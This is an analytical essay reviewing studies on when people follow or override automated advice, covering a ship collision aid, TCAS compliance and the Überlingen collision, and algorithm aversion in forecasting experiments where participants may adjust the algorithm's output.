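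| Difficulty | Trials | Caskade's turn advice was right | Confidence shown | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| High | 12 | about 58% | 65–69% | 64.3% |

*When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) first reported that displaying confidence changed neither compliance nor safety. Students who saw it followed 75.3 per cent of the turn advice, compared with 72.2 per cent for the others, and the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly either. One reason may be that the percentages were not very informative. Caskade never erred on the easy trials, but the display never showed more than 80 per cent, and its values varied far less than Caskade's actual accuracy. A student who believed the display would have had little reason to treat advice on easy and hard trials differently.

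The students distinguished right from wrong advice, following 75.3 per cent of the correct turns the aid recommended and 56.6 per cent of the wrong ones. They also complied less as problems got harder, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more when they needed help. The researchers suggest that visible errors on hard problems reduced trust, and perhaps that students overrated their own judgement. But they asked about trust only once, at the end, so they could not check whether it fell on the harder problems, and they reported no measure of self-confidence.

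### What strict following would have changed

The break-even rule gives an estimate of what the students lost by being free to refuse.

| Per student, over 32 turn trials | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice refused | 28% | 25% |
| Wrong advice refused | 32% | 43% |
| Right direction with free choice | 21.4 trials (67%) | 21.5 trials (67%) |
| Right direction with strict following | 28 trials (87.5%) | 24 trials (75%) |
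| Break-even rate for refusing correct advice | 4.6% | 14.5% |

Always following Caskade's advice would have added six or seven correct turns in the first experiment and two or three in the second. In the first, a student who caught all four of Caskade's errors but rejected 28 per cent of its correct advice would still have done worse than the aid, because she would have rejected almost eight good recommendations to avoid four bad ones.

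These estimates assume that a student who refused a wrong turn always chose the right one instead, which biases them in favor of free choice. They also assume that students required to follow the advice would always do so, and that all mistakes matter equally. Caskade's own scoring determines which turns count as right, and a captain who cared more about safety than about delay might disagree with it.

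Miss distance gives a rougher estimate of the harm. If students who refused correct turn advice in the first experiment had achieved the same distances as those who followed it, the average on those trials would have risen from roughly 53 to 61 pixels. Wrong advice seems to have done little damage in that experiment, since the average miss distance was 50.8 pixels when the advice was wrong, not significantly below the 54.5 when it was correct.

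The distances in the second experiment are harder to use. Students who followed wrong advice passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship, on average, while those who refused it passed about 21 pixels away. Taken literally, this means that refusing wrong advice was more dangerous than following it. But when correct and wrong advice are combined, students who refused to turn right passed slightly farther from the other ship than those who agreed. Both results can hold only if refusing correct advice to turn right made the passage safer, which is the reverse of the first experiment's result. A labelling error seems at least as likely, so the count of correct turns is a more reliable measure.

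Most of the loss in the second experiment came from the easier problems. On the nine easy trials, students refused between one and two recommendations each, and every refusal was a mistake. On the 12 hardest, they refused about 4.3 each, while Caskade gave five wrong recommendations. If they caught errors there at their usual rate of 43 per cent, about half of those refusals were justified, and free choice made little overall difference. An employer might do better to require compliance only where the aid is almost certainly right. The aid would have to identify those cases in advance, which the researchers guaranteed here by deciding where the errors would fall.

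### Trust and confidence in one's own skill

Students who trusted Caskade more also tended to follow it more. In the first experiment, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variation in compliance. This correlation may be based on far fewer than 72 people, because many students may not have completed the questionnaire. Pharmer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.36 between trust and score as not significant, which would happen only with a sample of about 30 or fewer. In the second experiment, the correlations between trust and compliance were 0.59 with the confidence display and 0.67 without it.

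Even a correlation of 0.45 is high for this field. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation at Colorado State, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between rated trust and actual dependence on automation, including those from the ship studies. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged about 0.15. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) propose that trust affects dependence only when the operator has a clear choice and something is at risk. The students in the ship studies could ignore the aid but risked only points. A mandate would remove that choice, even though the operators would face real risk.

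Patton then ran three experiments on whether people switch on optional automation. In the first, 150 students matched package codes while watching for trucks that were ready to leave, and could choose an automated alert for the trucks. Those who never chose the alert trusted it less and were more confident in their own ability than those who did. In the third, 86 people tried to identify which ship on a screen was hunting or shadowing theirs, with an optional aid that highlighted suspect ships. Self-confidence predicted use of the aid better than trust did (correlations of −0.28 and 0.12), and trust minus self-confidence predicted it slightly better still (0.32).

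Even the best predictor explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in use. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because participants rated their trust and confidence after the trials in which they chose whether to use the aid. Relying on the aid might well make someone less sure of managing without it.

Self-confidence is a reasonable guide to when to use an aid only if people judge their own skill well. In Patton's second experiment, 50 people did a version of the hostile-ship task. They correctly identified the ship and its behaviour 26 per cent of the time by hand and 43 per cent of the time with the aid. But people who did badly by hand were no more likely to switch the aid on than those who did well (a correlation of 0.007). If Caskade's users judged their own skill equally poorly, that would help to explain why they refused so much good advice.

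### Does a harder task make people want help?

In Patton's truck experiment, harder codes on the separate package task lowered performance and raised workload ratings, but did not make students significantly more likely to choose the alert. Sixty per cent chose it with hard codes and 55 per cent with easy ones. Their self-confidence on the truck task hardly changed, although they dispatched fewer trucks on time.

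People used the highlighting aid more when the automated task itself was harder. In the third experiment, they used it 45 per cent of the time with two other ships on the screen, 78 per cent with 15 and 83 per cent with 28. To test whether people were responding to the task's actual difficulty or to how difficult it felt, Patton had one group start with two ships and another with 28, expecting 15 ships to seem harder to the first group. The two groups rated 15 ships about equally difficult, so this comparison could not separate the two explanations.

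Patton's abstract lists perceived workload as an influence on use of the aid, and average workload ratings did rise along with use. But when she estimated each factor's separate contribution, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted whether operators asked for help, and perceived workload did not. The Army aviators, by contrast, followed prompts more often when they rated their workload higher.

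On harder problems, people were more willing to switch on Patton's aid but less willing to follow Caskade, although both aids became less accurate. This may be because people who switched on Patton's highlight could still give a different answer, while those who followed Caskade gave up their own choice of turn. An employer who requires operators to keep an aid switched on therefore asks much less of them than one who requires them to obey it, and might meet less resistance.

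Changing how operators are trained might also increase use of the aid without making it mandatory. In the truck experiment, students who first did each version of the task by hand chose the alert 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who started with the alert (*p* = .04). Patton had predicted the reverse, and suggests that working unaided first made the benefit of the alert easier to see.

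## Aircraft collision warnings that pilots must obey

Pilots must obey the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells them to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The rule exists because ignoring a warning puts both aircraft in danger, whereas a student who ignored the ship collision aid risked only a poor score. In most aircraft the pilot still flies the manoeuvre, so TCAS is an everyday example of mandatory advice.

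### How TCAS keeps aircraft apart

TCAS uses radio signals between aircraft to work out another aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed, independently of air traffic control. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, in which a synthetic voice calls out an instruction such as "climb, climb" and the vertical speed indicator marks the rates to fly in green and those to avoid in red.

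SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) explains that TCAS assumes the pilot begins to respond after five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g. From level flight, the aircraft needs about three more seconds to reach the usual target vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advisory.

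When both aircraft receive advisories, their computers coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. Neither crew sees what TCAS has told the other. Suppose two aircraft at the same height each have 30 seconds to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, which moves them 750 feet. If both pilots follow their advisories, they pass 1,500 feet apart. If one follows and the other stays level, they pass 750 feet apart, and if one follows while the other moves the same way, they may collide. If both did the opposite of their advisories, they would also pass 1,500 feet apart, because it doesn't matter which aircraft climbs as long as the other descends.

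The break-even rule for overriding advice doesn't account for this, because it assumes a single operator whose outcome depends only on their own choice. If each of two pilots independently goes the wrong way one time in ten, exactly one of them does so in 18 per cent of encounters, and the pilot who obeyed is in as much danger as the one who did not. A regulator therefore has a reason to require obedience even from pilots with good judgement, much as even good drivers are required to keep to one side of the road.

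That reason applies when both aircraft receive an advisory, which happened in 172 of 1,084 encounters in a year of European radar data. In the others, only one aircraft received an advisory, so the rule for a single operator fits better, although the people in the other aircraft still share the risk.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 with a crew of two was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, controlled from Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute of both flights from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

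| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb just as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb advisory; the instructor in command replies, "He is guiding us down" | |
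| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the aircraft continues down | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. From the first resolution advisory to the collision, the recorded heights of the two aircraft never differed by more than 128 feet, the smallest step in the record. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended alongside the Tupolev. Staying level would have been much safer for the Tupolev than descending against its advisory, because the Boeing, flying the same path, would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

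The controller gave the Tupolev both instructions to descend before the Boeing's crew reported their own descent, so he did not know that both aircraft would be descending. The BFU found that he had noticed the conflict too late, and that his employer had for years tolerated night shifts in which one controller worked while the other rested.

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between following the controller's instruction and following the collision warning, and the documents then in force gave conflicting guidance. Several of them came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards.

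| Document | Guidance |
|---|---|
| ICAO flight procedures | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict |
| ICAO technical annex | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, especially when both aircraft have one |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Pilots must follow the advisory unless they invoke emergency authority |
| Tu-154M operations manual | Looking out and carrying out controllers' instructions are the most important protection; TCAS is an additional instrument |
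| European training leaflet, 1998 | If a controller and TCAS conflict, pilots should follow TCAS |
| German guidance, 2000 | Pilots should follow TCAS unless they can see the other aircraft and decide that they need not deviate; they should never do the opposite |

The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier near-collision in almost the same circumstances, in Japan in January 2001, between two airliners carrying 677 people.

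ICAO has since given resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions. Pilots must follow an advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens their own aircraft, according to a summary by OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in flight operations. The summary makes no exception for pilots who can see the other aircraft, and the Brazilian government's *Aderência às manobras de TCAS/RA* warns pilots never to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the TCAS display.

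The problem continued after the rule was made clearer. In June 2011, an Airbus A319 near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of another aircraft. Swiss investigators found that one crew had followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to an Aviation Herald summary that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

### How often pilots comply

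The newest European figures come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), two safety specialists at Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, from more than nine million flight hours, and could assess about 1,030 of them, using two methods.

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed target. Method B also allows for the pilot's five-second reaction time and the time the aircraft needs to accelerate. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed vertical speed in the wrong direction.

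| Response | Method A after 8 seconds | Method A after 12 seconds | Method B after 8 seconds | Method B after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | Counted as too weak | Counted as too weak | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, called the trend alarming and repeated the finding that 34 per cent of aircraft had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Method B shows that this figure is misleading. Very few pilots flew against their advisory the way the Tupolev's crew did. Method A can count a fast-descending aircraft as manoeuvring in the opposite direction if it is still descending eight seconds after an advisory to level off, even though the pilot is already slowing the descent.

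Even so, the 55 per cent figure may overstate how readily pilots obey. Nearly two-thirds of the advisories were to level off, and TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards a height 1,000 feet from another. The pilot was about to level off anyway, so following the advisory often meant carrying out the original plan. Advisories to climb or descend are a better test of obedience, and by Method B pilots had followed only 85 of 270 after eight seconds.

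The results were worst when the aircraft had been flying level, as both were at Überlingen. Of 38 such aircraft told to climb or descend, two followed the advisory and 24 showed no response. The numbers are small, and the radar system updated only every four seconds, so it could have missed the start of some manoeuvres. But TCAS also had to strengthen or reverse some advisories, or change them to a climb or descent, because the first had not worked. By Method A, pilots correctly followed only nine of these 29 advisories, which is worrying even though the method is harsh.

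Data from close encounters suggest that compliance helps. Among aircraft that passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, the average vertical gap after a climb advisory was 625 feet when pilots followed it and 297 feet when they did not respond. However, the 625-foot average comes from only two pilots. The comparison also excludes pilots who gained more than 1,000 feet of separation, which probably makes compliance look less useful than it was. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol acknowledged the study was not well suited to measuring the effect on safety directly.

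Pilots did better in a simulator study by Pritchett and Fleming (2013), *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. The pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration on average, and fully in 68 per cent of runs. The 96.6 per cent figure is not comparable with Eurocontrol's, because a pilot can comply for most of an advisory and still be late at the eight-second check. Pilots in a simulator may also expect something to go wrong.

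### Why pilots deviate

In the radar data, pilots correctly followed only four of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet, as measured by Method A. Aircraft at that height usually close too fast for a sighting to help much. The result therefore does not fit well with the common explanation that pilots ignore TCAS when they can see the other aircraft, which is easier at low altitude.

Controllers' instructions probably matter more. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots who get an advisory to level off often wait until they reach the height the controller assigned. The advisory may look like a false alarm to them, because TCAS reacts to the closing speed while they know they are about to level off. Inagaki says TCAS does occasionally issue unnecessary advisories. But the advisory also protects pilots who have misheard the assigned height, and they cannot easily tell from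 the cockpit whether it is necessary.

Some pilots want to comply but misunderstand the command. In *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, Learmount describes an A319 pilot who received the advisory "adjust vertical speed" while climbing. It meant he should reduce his rate of climb, but he increased it sharply. The version of TCAS now required in Europe uses the clearer command "level off".

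Training is another weakness. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots practise the more demanding advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. Only about 5 per cent of pilots involved in cases of non-compliance had received no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of recent training cannot explain most cases. Better training might still help, since Pritchett and Fleming found their training programme effective, whereas changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

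Radar cannot show whether a pilot distrusted TCAS, was too busy or flew the manoeuvre imprecisely. Obedience to a mandate is also poor evidence of trust, as it was for the Army aviators under forced automation. At Überlingen, the instructor's reply suggests that he trusted the controller more than TCAS, but he may still have thought TCAS reliable. Workload may also have affected communication. Under European guidance, pilots were to inform the controller of an advisory "as soon as time and workload permit", and the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to do so.

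A mandate can remove some of these causes, such as uncertainty about what to do when TCAS and a controller disagree, but it does not make pilots faster or more precise. By Method B, weak responses were more than three times as common as no response, and some of the pilots who responded weakly were presumably trying to obey.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus offers an autopilot that carries out the advisory itself. *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, a press article reposted by 50SkyShades, reports that the company did this partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The aircraft now complies if the pilot does nothing, but she can still disconnect the autopilot, so the arrangement is close to management by exception.

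That change of default could make a large difference. If every pilot in the radar study who failed to respond had been using such an autopilot, the share following the advisory after eight seconds would have risen from 55 to 64 per cent. If the autopilot had also corrected every weak response, the share would have reached 95 per cent. This is an upper limit, reached only if the autopilot always worked and no pilot interfered.

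Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents the autopilot function as one answer to the high rate of non-compliance, along with a second function meant to prevent alerts. Preventing them makes sense if many come from aircraft that were about to level off anyway. Fewer needless alerts might also make pilots take the remaining ones more seriously.

In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator study, carrying out the advisory automatically increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which one aircraft climbs through the other's height. Awkward geometry alone should not make an automatic manoeuvre worse, so pilots may have taken back control. A crossing climb at first brings the aircraft closer to the other's height, which could look like a mistake to a pilot who had not chosen it. If pilots did take back control, automation removed the delay but made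 some of them more likely to refuse the advisory.

Automatic flight should also reduce workload during the manoeuvre, because the pilot no longer has to follow the vertical speed indicator by hand. But she still has to watch the autopilot, look for terrain and speak to the controller. Experiments would have to measure workload to show whether it falls much.

Requiring pilots to follow resolution advisories, or having the autopilot fly them, helps only if TCAS issues them. Michalski and Drozdowski found that a small number of aircraft flew each day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic advisories.

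### Who should decide when time is short

Under the principle of human-centred automation, which Inagaki traces to Charles Billings and David Woods, a pilot should be able to stop an autopilot that is flying the advisory. One argument for the principle is that computers can fail or receive bad data, so if a computer had final authority, people would have to monitor it closely on top of their other work.

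The person and the machine may also work against each other. In the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which Inagaki describes, the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot responded to his downward push as it would to a disturbance, by pushing up harder. A machine that overrides people for their safety could also work against them if it wrongly inferred what they wanted.

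Inagaki's main counterexample to the principle is the rejected takeoff described at the start. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below the takeoff decision speed, V1, but continue if it has reached V1. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure.

His model compares the expected loss from each way of assigning authority after an alert sounds. He therefore gives authority to the pilot at low speeds, and to the computer when the speed is very close to V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

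A simplified example shows why speed matters. Suppose that 5 per cent of alerts are false, that the computer stops the aircraft after every alert, and that a needless stop is a loss of one unit. The computer's expected loss is then 0.05 units per alert. Suppose the pilot recognises false alerts but hesitates one time in ten. Early in the takeoff, plenty of runway is left, so a late stop might add a loss of only 0.1 units, and the pilot's expected loss is 0.01. Just below V1, an aircraft doing 150 knots uses about 77 metres of runway every second. If a late stop at that speed is a loss of 100 units, the pilot's expected loss is ten, and the computer should decide despite its false alerts.

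This result depends on how bad each outcome is assumed to be and on how often pilots hesitate. In this example, a pilot who never hesitated would do better than the computer at any speed. The model therefore supports Inagaki's objection to a universal rule more strongly than it supports any particular speed for handing over authority.

A collision warning leaves more time than a takeoff decision, but not much. In the radar study, climb advisories lasted 13 seconds on average, and a standard response from level flight takes eight seconds to reach the required vertical speed. The need to coordinate with another aircraft is a further reason to obey, and it does not apply to takeoff. A pilot may be able to judge her own engine, but she cannot see what TCAS has told the other crew.

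A pilot may know about dangers to her own aircraft that TCAS has not taken into account, such as terrain or an approaching stall. The present rule makes exceptions for these dangers, and they are a good reason to let her disconnect an autopilot that is flying an advisory. A controller's contrary instruction is a much weaker reason, because the controller may not know about the advisory given to either aircraft.

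## Perceived control and forecasts that people may adjust

Pilots have to follow a collision warning, but people who forecast sales or exam results can often decide whether to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even if it forecasts better than they do. Most of their participants chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its record, but those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose human forecasts.

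An employer could respond by making the algorithm compulsory. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a milder remedy, letting people change the algorithm's forecasts slightly.

### A small right to adjust

Participants in all three of their studies predicted the percentile ranks of real American high school students on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile did better than about 70 per cent of the others. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. An algorithm made forecasts from the same nine facts, and participants knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

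In the first two studies, most participants made a single choice before they forecast the ranks of 20 students. They could earn their bonus with their own forecasts, made without seeing the algorithm's, or with the algorithm's forecasts. For some, choosing the algorithm meant committing to all its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

The first study had 288 participants in a university laboratory, who received $10 for an hour of experiments and up to $5 more for accuracy. The second had 816 online workers, who received $1 and up to 50 cents more. The last column of the table shows how much lower each group's forecast error was than that of people in the same study who could not make any changes. The difference is measured in standard deviations and calculated from the paper's *t*-tests.

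| Study | Permitted adjustment | Chose the algorithm | Average adjustment, in percentiles | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32% | – | – |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 4.7 | 0.56 |
| 1 | Any amount on 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 | 0.51 |
| 1 | Any amount on every forecast | No choice offered | 8.2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | None | 47% | – | – |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 | 0.26 |
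| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 | 0.28 |

People were much more likely to choose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. Participants who could move a forecast by only two percentiles chose the algorithm almost as often as those who could move it by ten. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot.

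That is a plausible reading, though the researchers inferred the wish for control from people's choices and did not measure their sense of control. The wording of the options may also have affected those choices. People who could not adjust the algorithm's estimates had to choose to use "only" those estimates, while the option to use and adjust them did not include the word "only". People also seem to dislike committing themselves to any adviser, human or algorithm, that they expect to make mistakes. In a supplementary study, allowing adjustments raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent.

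The group that could change every forecast by any amount saw all the algorithm's forecasts, so it received ordinary optional advice. Its members' forecasts differed more from the algorithm's than those of people who had chosen to use the algorithm and could adjust its forecasts within limits. But no one in the unrestricted group had an average error above 28 percentiles, probably because they had all seen a sensible starting point.

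### Why harmful adjustments can still reduce the average error

Suppose that an algorithm's forecasts are off by 17.5 percentiles on average, that people's adjustments raise this to 18, and that people who forecast alone are off by 24. If 47 out of 100 people accept the algorithm's forecasts unchanged and the rest forecast alone, the average error is 20.9. If letting people adjust the forecasts persuades 70 of them to use the algorithm, the average error falls to 19.8. The adjustments make the algorithm's forecasts slightly worse on average, but 23 more people use them instead of making much worse forecasts of their own.

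More generally, let *m* be the algorithm's error, *h* the error of people who forecast alone, and *c* the error that adjusting adds. Let *u*₀ be the share of people who use the algorithm when they can't adjust it, and *u*₁ the share who use it when they can. The right to adjust reduces the average error by

(*u*₁ − *u*₀)(*h* − *m*) − *u*₁*c*.

The first part is the gain from wider use, and the second is the harm from adjusting. In the example, letting people adjust the forecasts produces less error than letting them accept or reject the algorithm outright, as long as adjusting adds less than 2.1 percentiles of error. But if an employer could make all 100 people use the algorithm unchanged, the average error would be 17.5, lower than under either arrangement.

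Small adjustments do little harm because the algorithm's errors are already large. If its errors follow a bell curve and people adjust its forecasts at random, moving each forecast by five percentiles adds only about 0.5 percentiles to the average error, because an adjustment reduces the algorithm's error almost as often as it increases it. In the first study, people who didn't see the algorithm's forecasts made forecasts that differed from them by 18.7 percentiles on average. Random changes of that size would add about six percentiles to the average error, which is 13 times the increase from five-percentile changes, although the changes are less than four times as large.

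This would explain an odd result in the second study. People who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts by up to ten percentiles made more accurate forecasts than people who could make no changes (*p* = .009), even though their forecasts were not significantly closer to the algorithm's on average (*p* = .475). The first group made many small departures from the algorithm, while people in the second group either followed it exactly or ignored it.

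### Replications with share prices and bicycles

Two later experiments repeated the comparison with other tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 German students forecast a share price that averaged €100. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 online participants forecast hourly bicycle rentals, which averaged 190, with a model that was off by about 80.

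| | Share price, no adjustment | Share price, up to €5 | Bicycles, no adjustment | Bicycles, up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm | 44% | 69% | 51% | 74% |
| Average error of the whole group | €16.18 | €15.14 | 128 bicycles | 110 bicycles |

In both experiments, a significantly larger share of people chose the algorithm when they were allowed to adjust its forecasts. The share price results closely match the worked example. Students who used the algorithm unchanged were off by €13.40, those who adjusted it by €13.52, and those who relied on their own forecasts by €18.28. Adjusting the forecasts barely reduced accuracy, and the gain came from more people using the algorithm.

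Adjusting a model's forecasts does not always make them less accurate. Bohlen and colleagues report that 68 participants forecast more accurately than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Each made only 20 forecasts, so some were presumably lucky, but others may have spotted real weaknesses in the model.

Both experiments also tested other ways of making the algorithm more acceptable, without clear success. Bohlen and colleagues showed half their participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Among participants who had a choice, 64 per cent of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not (*p* = .724). People who saw the charts made slightly smaller errors, but this difference was also not significant (*p* = .09), and the researchers estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect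 such a small effect reliably. Showing students the ship collision aid's confidence level also did not change how often they followed it.

Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group of students influence the algorithm's input by deciding, before it made any forecasts, how much weight it should give to market sentiment. Fifty-eight per cent of them chose the algorithm, not significantly more than the 44 per cent who chose it when they had no influence (*p* = .144). The researchers conclude that people want the final say over the result. However, 58 per cent is also not significantly less than the 69 per cent who chose the algorithm when they could adjust its output (*p* is about .25), and the students knew that sentiment was the weakest of the four influences on the price. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which control over the choice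 of model and its settings increased satisfaction and reduced later adjustments. Control over the input may therefore still be useful.

### Choosing an algorithm, trusting it and forecasting well

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people's use of an algorithm, their trust in it and their performance with it can move in different directions. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did the same exam-ranking task. They chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimates unchanged, while others could adjust them freely.

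| | No adjustment | Free adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over the other person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the forecasts they submitted, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Participants who were allowed to adjust forecasts chose the algorithm more often and felt more confident, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate (*p* = .04). Choosing the algorithm more often could not improve accuracy, because both sources were equally good and participants could not reject both and forecast alone. The experiment therefore measures only the harm to accuracy from adjusting, not any benefit from wider use of the algorithm.

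Most people preferred the algorithm even when they could not adjust it, which seems to contradict algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, also argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. These findings conflict less with algorithm aversion if people distrust an algorithm mainly when the alternative is their own judgement. Sele and Chugunova left participants' own forecasts out of the choice so that overconfidence would not affect it.

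Their participants were also poor at correcting serious mistakes. They changed 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter of estimates and 64 per cent of the rest, and their changes to the least accurate quarter were smaller. Sele and Chugunova take this as a sign that people are not an effective safeguard against an algorithm's serious errors. But participants had only the facts that the algorithm had used and received no feedback, so they had little to help them tell which estimates were badly wrong. Someone with extra information, such as a teacher who knew the student, might have done better.

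Dietvorst and colleagues' third study comes closest to a test of compulsion, because nobody could decline the algorithm in the first round. The 818 online workers received $1 and up to $1 more for accuracy. For the first ten forecasts, the researchers randomly assigned half of the workers to use the algorithm's forecasts unchanged, a quarter to adjust them by up to ten percentiles and a quarter to adjust them freely. The first group only looked at each forecast, so its condition was forced automation rather than mandatory advice.

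Compulsion made that group the least satisfied with how it had made its forecasts, by just over half a standard deviation compared with either of the others. But it was also the most accurate group, significantly more so than people who could adjust freely (*p* = .021), though not than those with the ten-percentile limit (*p* = .531). The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence that the method had worked well.

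For ten more forecasts, participants could choose their method. In every group, more than 80 per cent used the algorithm in some form, so being forced to use it had not put many people off. But only 12 per cent of those who had been forced chose to use it unchanged, compared with 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust it. By the end, people who had been able to adjust it also had more confidence in the algorithm relative to their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that freedom to adjust improved people's opinion of the algorithm. They acknowledge that the choices may instead have differed because people in the forced group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so had no feedback on how well they did. The same lack of feedback could have kept their confidence in themselves high.

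The second round also gives good evidence for limiting adjustments. People offered the option of adjusting by up to ten percentiles forecast more accurately than people offered the option of adjusting freely. Those who chose limited adjustment were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose free adjustment and 24.5 for those who forecast alone. In the first round, people with limited freedom had been about as satisfied as people with complete freedom.

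### Do some people need control more than others?

If people value control for its own sake, those who want it most might work badly with a computer that takes over tasks. Bubb-Lewis and Scerbo tested this in a chapter of the volume edited by Scerbo and Mouloua. They gave university students a questionnaire on desire for control and selected 64 with high or low scores. The students used a travel-planning program with help from a talking computer partner, secretly played by the experimenters. The partner took over the next step if a student neither spoke nor pressed a key for 30 seconds, and it interrupted repeatedly if a task took more than three minutes.

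Desire for control had no effect on how many tasks the students completed, and students with high and low scores found the partner about equally helpful. But those with high scores found it easier to communicate with the partner. They enjoyed the session more than the others when they could speak to the partner only in set keywords, but less when it took over and they could not speak to it at all.

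Bubb-Lewis and Scerbo suggest that students with a high desire for control saw the computer as a tool rather than a rival. That may be right, but every student faced takeovers by the computer, so the experiment could not show whether such people do better when they can refuse help. Only 16 students used each of the four ways of communicating, too few to give much confidence in the difference in enjoyment.

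### When the system undoes what its user has just done

People mind less when a computer takes over while they are idle than when it reverses their decision. In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023) studied conflicts between users and automation with 324 people who used a simulated smart home online. In a typical conflict, the user turns on a light and the system turns it off to save energy. The researchers varied how strongly the system's actions conflicted with the user's wishes, how often it acted, and its level of automation.

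Conflicts reduced trust and acceptance more at higher levels of automation. This fits the idea that people resent losing control, but a conflict also has worse consequences when the system can act on its own. A user can ignore a bad recommendation to turn off the light, but she can't see if the system turns it off automatically. The researchers would need to make the consequences equally bad at each level to separate the two explanations.

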